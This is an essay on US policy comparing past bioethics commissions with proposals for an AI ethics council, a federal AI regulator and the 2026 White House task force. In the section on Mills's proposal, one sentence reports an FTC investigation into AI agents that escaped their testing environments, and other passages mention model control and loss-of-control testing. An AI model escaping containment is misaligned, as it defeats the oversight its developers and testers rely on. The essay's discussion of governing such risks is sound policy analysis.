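*Defining Death* was influential partly because of its timing. Capron, who directed that commission's staff, treats its subject as one on which years of debate had already produced general agreement. Some of Gray's respondents credited the report with speeding up uniform state laws, a real but smaller effect than changing the direction of policy. The research rules had a different advantage, because Congress had demanded action and the government, which funded much of the research, could attach conditions to the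 money.

Gray found that good reports tended to fail when powerful interests controlled the necessary change and nobody outside was pushing for it, or when the recommendations had no particular target. The early 1980s commission's report on informed consent lacked a particular target. It asked doctors in general to share decisions with patients, and one respondent said that "doctors don't take informed consent seriously." But the life-sustaining treatment report did reach doctors, hospitals and judges, who had urgent cases to decide and wanted guidance.

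The record only partly supports having Congress create the next commission. Several of the failures in Gray's survey were topics that Congress had assigned and that neither the members nor the staff director cared much about. The life-sustaining treatment report, by contrast, was the commission's own idea. The ethics committee that Congress created and appointed later in the 1980s published nothing.

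### The power to make an agency answer

The two congressional commissions had what Capron calls "action-forcing authority," which no presidential commission has had. They could make an agency answer a recommendation publicly by a deadline, but could not make it comply. The law governing the early 1980s commission let it recommend changes to any federal agency's rules, policies or guidelines. The agency then had 60 days to publish the recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invite public comments. Within 180 days of publication, it had to announce either that it would adopt the recommendation or why it would not.

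Capron admits that the power was weaker than it sounds. The commission could not punish an agency that missed the deadline and could only hope that Congress would intervene. After the commission closed, nobody was left to complain. Agencies also had a deadline only for responding to a recommendation, not for carrying it out. Federal agencies took about a decade to agree on and issue the uniform research rules that the commission recommended in 1981. They never acted on its 1982 report about compensating people injured in research, despite four decades of prodding.

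Some of the commission's former staff told Gray that the compensation report had failed partly because agencies had no duty to respond. They were probably mistaken, since Capron cites the section of the statute that imposed the duty. But if people who worked for the commission did not remember the duty, it is unlikely to have worried the agencies much.

Gray thought the duty to respond was particularly important for the 1970s commission's proposals on regulation, although none of his respondents from that commission mentioned it. Both views can be right, because requiring a response helps when an agency is undecided or slow but does little when it has already decided to refuse. The duty would at least have been useful after the synthetic biology report, because agencies would have had to explain what they were doing about each recommendation addressed to them, instead of leaving an outside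 institute to find out.

### Whether advice matters if nobody adopts it

The Hastings Center essay on what should follow the Bush council, subtitled "Who Cares What It Does?", makes a case for indifference on the grounds that commissions have never controlled policy. A commission's chair has far less staff and standing than the national security adviser, who can coordinate departments and speak for the president. Much American bioethics policy is also made outside the federal government, by state legislatures, courts, professional societies, insurers, and individual patients and doctors.

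The last point is correct, but it is not a good reason to ignore commissions. *Defining Death* influenced policy through state legislatures, and the report on life-sustaining treatment did so largely through courts and hospitals. The essay's conclusion is more hopeful than its subtitle. It suggests, for instance, that a national commission could collect data on the results of different state policies, which individual states have little incentive to do.

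Brian and Cook-Deegan argue that a commission can legitimately be used to give officials time to think while tempers cool, as well as to change policy directly. In 1980, leaders of three major religious organizations warned President Carter about the dangers of genetic engineering, and the White House passed the subject to the bioethics commission. Politicians often use commissions to get rid of awkward subjects, but this delay did some good because the commission used it to work out how oversight could continue. Its report, *Splicing Life* (1982), calmed some of the fears and helped lead to an NIH committee on human gene therapy.

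Brian and Cook-Deegan go further and find "tremendous value" in leading a national debate even if policymakers are not receptive. They may be right, but the claim is difficult to test, and they acknowledge that there are no agreed criteria for judging these commissions. Almost any commission that holds public meetings and publishes reports could claim to have led a debate. To show that it educated anyone, its defenders would need evidence that the public or a profession came to think or behave differently. Gray, by contrast, concluded from his respondents' answers that people who serve on commissions consider even a well-argued report a failure if it changes nothing in the world. By that standard, the Bush council is the hardest of the three to judge, because public reflection was so much of its purpose.

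The most recent official case for commissions makes stronger claims about their effects. In February 2022 the National Academies (2022) asked the White House science office to bring back a presidential bioethics commission, and attached a white paper by Wolf, Charo and colleagues. *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission* credits every major commission since 1974 with some influence. Several of its writers had served on these commissions and were assessing their own work: Charo and Capron on the Clinton commission, Dresser on the Bush council and Christine Grady on the Obama commission.

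Wolf and colleagues make weaker claims about the more recent commissions. They say the *Belmont Report* laid the foundation for today's oversight of research. They say the Clinton commission "informed" current policies on stored human tissue and on research in poorer countries, which fits what Eiseman found at the agencies. They credit the Bush council with "influential analysis" of human enhancement but name no decision that it influenced. They say the Obama commission "anticipated" the challenges of synthetic biology, which is a claim about foresight rather than influence. They also credit it with shaping federal investment in the BRAIN Initiative, a large neuroscience program. That would be a substantial achievement, but they do not explain what the commission changed.

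In its covering letter, the National Academies cited the rules on testing human subjects and on organ donation as examples of impact that Americans now take for granted. The rules on human subjects go back to the *Belmont Report* and the commission that wrote it. The organ donation example presumably refers to *Defining Death*, since the legal definition of death determines when surgeons may remove a donor's vital organs. Neither example comes from a commission created by executive order.

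## Whether the model suits AI

Mills published his proposal online in November 2023, the month after President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. He complained in The New Atlantis that Biden, like leaders of both parties in Congress, had reached for regulation by reflex. His argument has four steps:

1. AI, like biotechnology, raises questions about human ends, meaning what people should want and what it is to be human.
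2. Federal regulation deals only with means, such as how to deploy a technology safely and fairly.
3. The Bush council handled questions about ends well.
4. A president should therefore appoint a similar council for AI.

### How well the argument holds

Mills bases his comparison of AI with biotechnology mainly on what AI researchers are trying to do. They want to simulate human intelligence, so they need some view of what it is. They also have to choose between building artificial general intelligence, which might one day replace people, and building tools that help people with particular tasks. That choice is his best example. Safety tests could not settle it even if a company could pursue either aim safely, though Mills does not put it this way.

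But AI is much broader than cloning. Mills lists uses ranging from drug discovery to warfare and art. The Bush council could study a single procedure, and Congress had two obvious places to draw a legal line. There is no obvious place to draw one for a question as broad as whether AI should replace people. Mills doesn't address this difficulty. A council could reduce it by choosing narrower subjects, such as whether companies should sell chatbot companions to children.

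Mills was also too quick to dismiss the danger. In 2023 he referred to "outlandish and sci-fi-like scenarios of technological apocalypse." Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that by October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research nonprofit, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. Baird (2026) writes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the heads of the leading AI developers are asking for a slowdown. The question of how to keep control of an AI system, which is about means, has become more urgent than Mills allowed. But whether to build systems that people may not be able to control is a question about ends, and Mills did ask whether anyone should be trying to create human-level AI at all.

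He objects to the moral vocabulary of the federal bureaucracy, not to regulation itself. The law that set up the government's main AI advisory committee, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section, supports his view. It gives the committee 13 topics, starting with American competitiveness. Ethics shares a topic with legal, safety and security issues, and the committee's task there is to judge whether the government's AI program addresses them "adequately."

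Congress, however, can legislate about ends. The Bush council asked Congress to ban reproductive cloning because it considered the practice unethical, which is a judgment about ends. Mills's contrast therefore applies much better to agencies, which carry out goals that others have set, than to lawmakers. This weakens his case for a president's council in particular, because a committee of Congress could hold the same debate.

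Mills acknowledges that critics found the Bush council short of technical expertise and prone to groupthink, and that the incoming Obama administration thought its aversion to consensus impractical. He replies that the council took fundamental questions seriously, and the cloning report supports this, but he does not answer each criticism. He also writes that ten members were "opposed" to research cloning, when three of them seem only to have wanted to wait. He wants a president to create a council that is comfortable with deep disagreement, which would need a president who is also comfortable with it. The removals of 2004 therefore matter to his conclusion, but he leaves them out.

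### Too powerful or too weak

Mills expects some critics to call an AI council too powerful and others to call it too weak. Some people thought the Bush council had too much power and accused it of imposing "theocratic" views under the guise of neutral expertise. Mills predicts that an AI council would mostly face the opposite complaint, from people who want the government to act more aggressively. He replies that the two complaints reflect a deeper conflict over technological change, and that a council could help people think through that conflict.

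This is evidence that people disagree about technology, but not that a council would help. The complaints also don't offset each other, because one is about a past bioethics council and the other is about a future AI council. Both could be true of a single council if it moved public debate toward the president's views but failed to change any law.

Mills answers the charge of excessive power by saying that his council would only advise. The charge of weakness is harder to answer. He concedes that a council would be "no silver bullet" but says it should give officials advice they can act on, as the Bush council tried to do. Yet Congress never enacted that council's unanimous proposal to ban reproductive cloning.

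### A private version

Mills now leads the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics, the closest attempt so far to carry out his idea. The institute, where Kass is a senior fellow emeritus, modeled it on the Bush council. Its 19 members include philosophers, theologians, lawyers and an Air Force officer. Three work for the institute and seven for Catholic universities or colleges, including four at Notre Dame.

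None of the members lists a job at an AI developer. This protects the council from one kind of conflict of interest, but Mills's essay had called for AI practitioners and for experts in computer science, mathematics and statistics. The members' listed posts include one in a computer science department and one evaluating AI for a hospital system. On this evidence, the council could face the same complaint about technical expertise that critics made about Bush's council.

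In their institute's undated founding statement, Boyd and colleagues say they want to begin with "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?", whereas most AI councils ask what to do about AI. They expect their question to lead to several ways of understanding human goals instead of one set of right answers, and they hope to get past the usual dispute over whether to develop AI rapidly or cautiously. This is Kass's approach with even less pressure to reach a recommendation, because Congress had unfinished cloning bills when Bush's council was working.

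The private council can show whether people from different fields can discuss such questions productively, but not whether officials would listen, because no president asked for its advice and no agency has to respond. It does avoid the Bush council's worst problem, since no president can replace its members.

Private groups sometimes influence official ones. Zoë Baird, a former head of the Markle Foundation, says that the foundation gathered a task force on national security in April 2002 and had a detailed blueprint for sharing intelligence within six months. According to Baird, agencies began carrying out the task force's recommendations, and the official commission on the September 11 attacks later incorporated them. Her account may be generous, since she ran the foundation, but it suggests that the American Enterprise Institute's council could influence an official body if its proposals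 are specific enough to adopt.

### Official and proposed bodies

None of the official or proposed bodies in the table below closely resembles the Bush council.

| | American Enterprise Institute council | National AI Advisory Committee | White House task force | Baird's proposed commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A private think tank | Secretary of Commerce, who can also remove members | The president | Congress would create it; Baird does not say who would choose members |
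| Members | 19 scholars and practitioners | 9 to 35 people from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories | Senior federal officials | Congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts |
| Openness | No legal duty to meet in public | Records open to the public; members' names on request | Probably no legal duty to meet in public | Not specified |
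| Duration | No stated end | No end date in law; charter lasts four years unless renewed | 120 days to report | Six months to a first report |
| Task | Ask what AI means for human flourishing | Advise on the government's AI program | Coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others; report on risks and opportunities | Advise Congress on how to regulate AI |

The National AI Advisory Committee has the permanence that Capron wants for a bioethics commission. Congress required it by law and exempted it from the rule under which most federal advisory committees expire. By mid-2024 it had published two annual reports, the first with 24 proposed actions for the White House (NAIAC, 2024). Eight days after Trump took office in January 2025, its members approved a draft report with ten priorities for the new administration (Akin Gump, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI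 Policy Issues*, 2025).

The committee has since shown little activity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that supports it, has a web page titled *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*. In November 2026 the page showed no scheduled meetings, and the list of members was available by email request. NIST was also inviting nominations, so the government has not abolished the committee. By July 2026 the Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 other committees, NPR (2026) reported.

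NIST does not explain the lack of meetings, but the committee's rules show how a permanent body can stop meeting. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), the committee should meet at least twice a year, but a federal official must call or approve every meeting and approve every agenda. An administration that does not want the committee's advice can decline to call a meeting. A law creating a permanent ethics council would also need to let its chair call meetings.

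The White House task force is a different kind of body. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary. The task force has no budget or authority in statute, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

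The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials. Every task force member named so far is a federal official, so the task force can probably meet in private.

The task force's 120 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and end in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting it commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability." All three concern risk rather than what AI is for. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

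On 4 October, before the science advisers had their assignment, Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that one of the task force's aims was to prevent "overregulation." Caplan's objection to the Bush council applies here too, because the president had indicated what he wanted before receiving the advice.

Baird's commission would be closer to Congress and more practical than Mills's council. Her four questions cover the government's role, the duties of companies that develop or use AI, the sharing of information about risks, and agreements with allies and China. She models it on the intelligence commissions that followed the Cold War and September 11, not on bioethics commissions. She wants it to reach consensus quickly, but she also wants some measures, including government safety reviews, to begin immediately without waiting for the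 commission.

### Where AI differs from biomedicine

The bioethics commissions did best where the government had leverage, for example over research that federal agencies paid for. A few companies build the most advanced AI, largely with private money. An AI council would often need to persuade a company instead of an agency, and if the company received no federal grants, the government could not use grant conditions to enforce the council's advice.

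The White House has won little from AI companies through persuasion. In September 2026 six companies signed a safety accord with no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. In December the six agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. An ethics council with no power to punish or reward companies should not expect to get more from them than the president has.

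Commissions can also gain influence by means other than government money. The report on life-sustaining treatment succeeded with doctors and judges who needed guidance. Teachers deciding whether pupils may use AI to write essays, or hospitals deciding whether a chatbot may deliver bad news, are in a similar position. This suggests that a council might do more good by addressing people who use AI than by addressing the companies that build it, though none of the advocates makes this argument.

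Baird's six-month timetable is realistic for a commission that already exists. The Clinton commission reported on cloning within about four months of the news about Dolly the sheep, and the Obama commission took about seven months to report on synthetic biology. A new commission would first need a law, members and staff. Baird called for one in late October 2026 and wants Congress ready to legislate by spring, which leaves almost no time to set it up.

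Even a quick report may be too slow for technical advice. The National Academies have used a faster format, a "rapid expert consultation," to examine what recent advances in AI mean for cybersecurity, according to *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026). An assessment of what the latest model can do may be useless within a year. Advice about ends probably stays useful longer, because an argument about whether a machine should raise a child depends little on the latest model's abilities. This favors Mills's kind of council over one that advises on technical safety.

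Industry ties are a harder problem because the people who know most about advanced AI tend to work, or to have worked, for the companies that sell it. The council preparing the task force's risk report is an extreme case. According to Scientific American, 12 of the 13 people Trump had named to it were leading technology executives, and the other was a university researcher. The executives include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, whose companies all signed the accord. They will advise on the accountability of AI models that their own companies make or supply chips for.

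Bioethics commissions faced a milder version of this problem when scientists advised on research that scientists wanted to do. One solution is to let companies testify but not vote. Similarly, NIST can appoint technical experts to assist the members of the National AI Advisory Committee without taking part in their deliberations. Members who are not engineers would still need to understand what the experts told them, so some would have to come from universities or from outside the industry's payroll altogether.

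The politics of AI also differ from those of embryos. A president could often predict a commission candidate's position on embryos from his or her view of abortion, but AI does not yet divide the parties so neatly. Mills expected objections both from libertarians and from people who want stronger regulation, and Cruz, a Republican, and Warnock, a Democrat, are proposing their 17-member council together. A president would find it harder to stack an AI council along party lines, at least for now, but could still fill it with friends in the industry or people who share his or her view of regulation. The choice of science advisers suggests that this is the more likely danger.

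### What a council could add to a regulator

The main AI bills in Congress propose regulators, not ethics councils. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some harms.

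Such a regulator could do things no ethics council can, such as stop a release, but it would have its own problems with independence. The White House recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's existing AI safety center to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). An advisory council could object to this arrangement but not prevent it.

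A council would be most useful on questions that a regulator's safety tests don't cover. A chatbot companion for children could pass every test for dangerous knowledge and loss of control, and someone would still have to decide whether children should have one. Kass raised the same kind of question about cloning. Congress could decide such questions without a council, but a report with the best case on each side would help.

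Deciding what counts as "dangerous" also involves moral choices. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects AI companies to set up a body to regulate themselves. He thinks that, left alone, they would define safety by whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in areas such as hacking and biology, and whether people can control it. He wants outside groups to press for other concerns, such as child safety and privacy. If the companies rejected their advice, the groups could object publicly or take the matter to a government overseer.

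Nguyen writes about industry standards, but Congress could give an ethics council a similar role alongside a federal regulator. The council could recommend which harms the regulator should test for, and the regulator would have to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal by a deadline. Capron's experience suggests that agencies may miss such deadlines when nobody enforces them. But a new regulator would have a reason to answer while it was still deciding what to measure, before its staff and the companies had settled into a routine.
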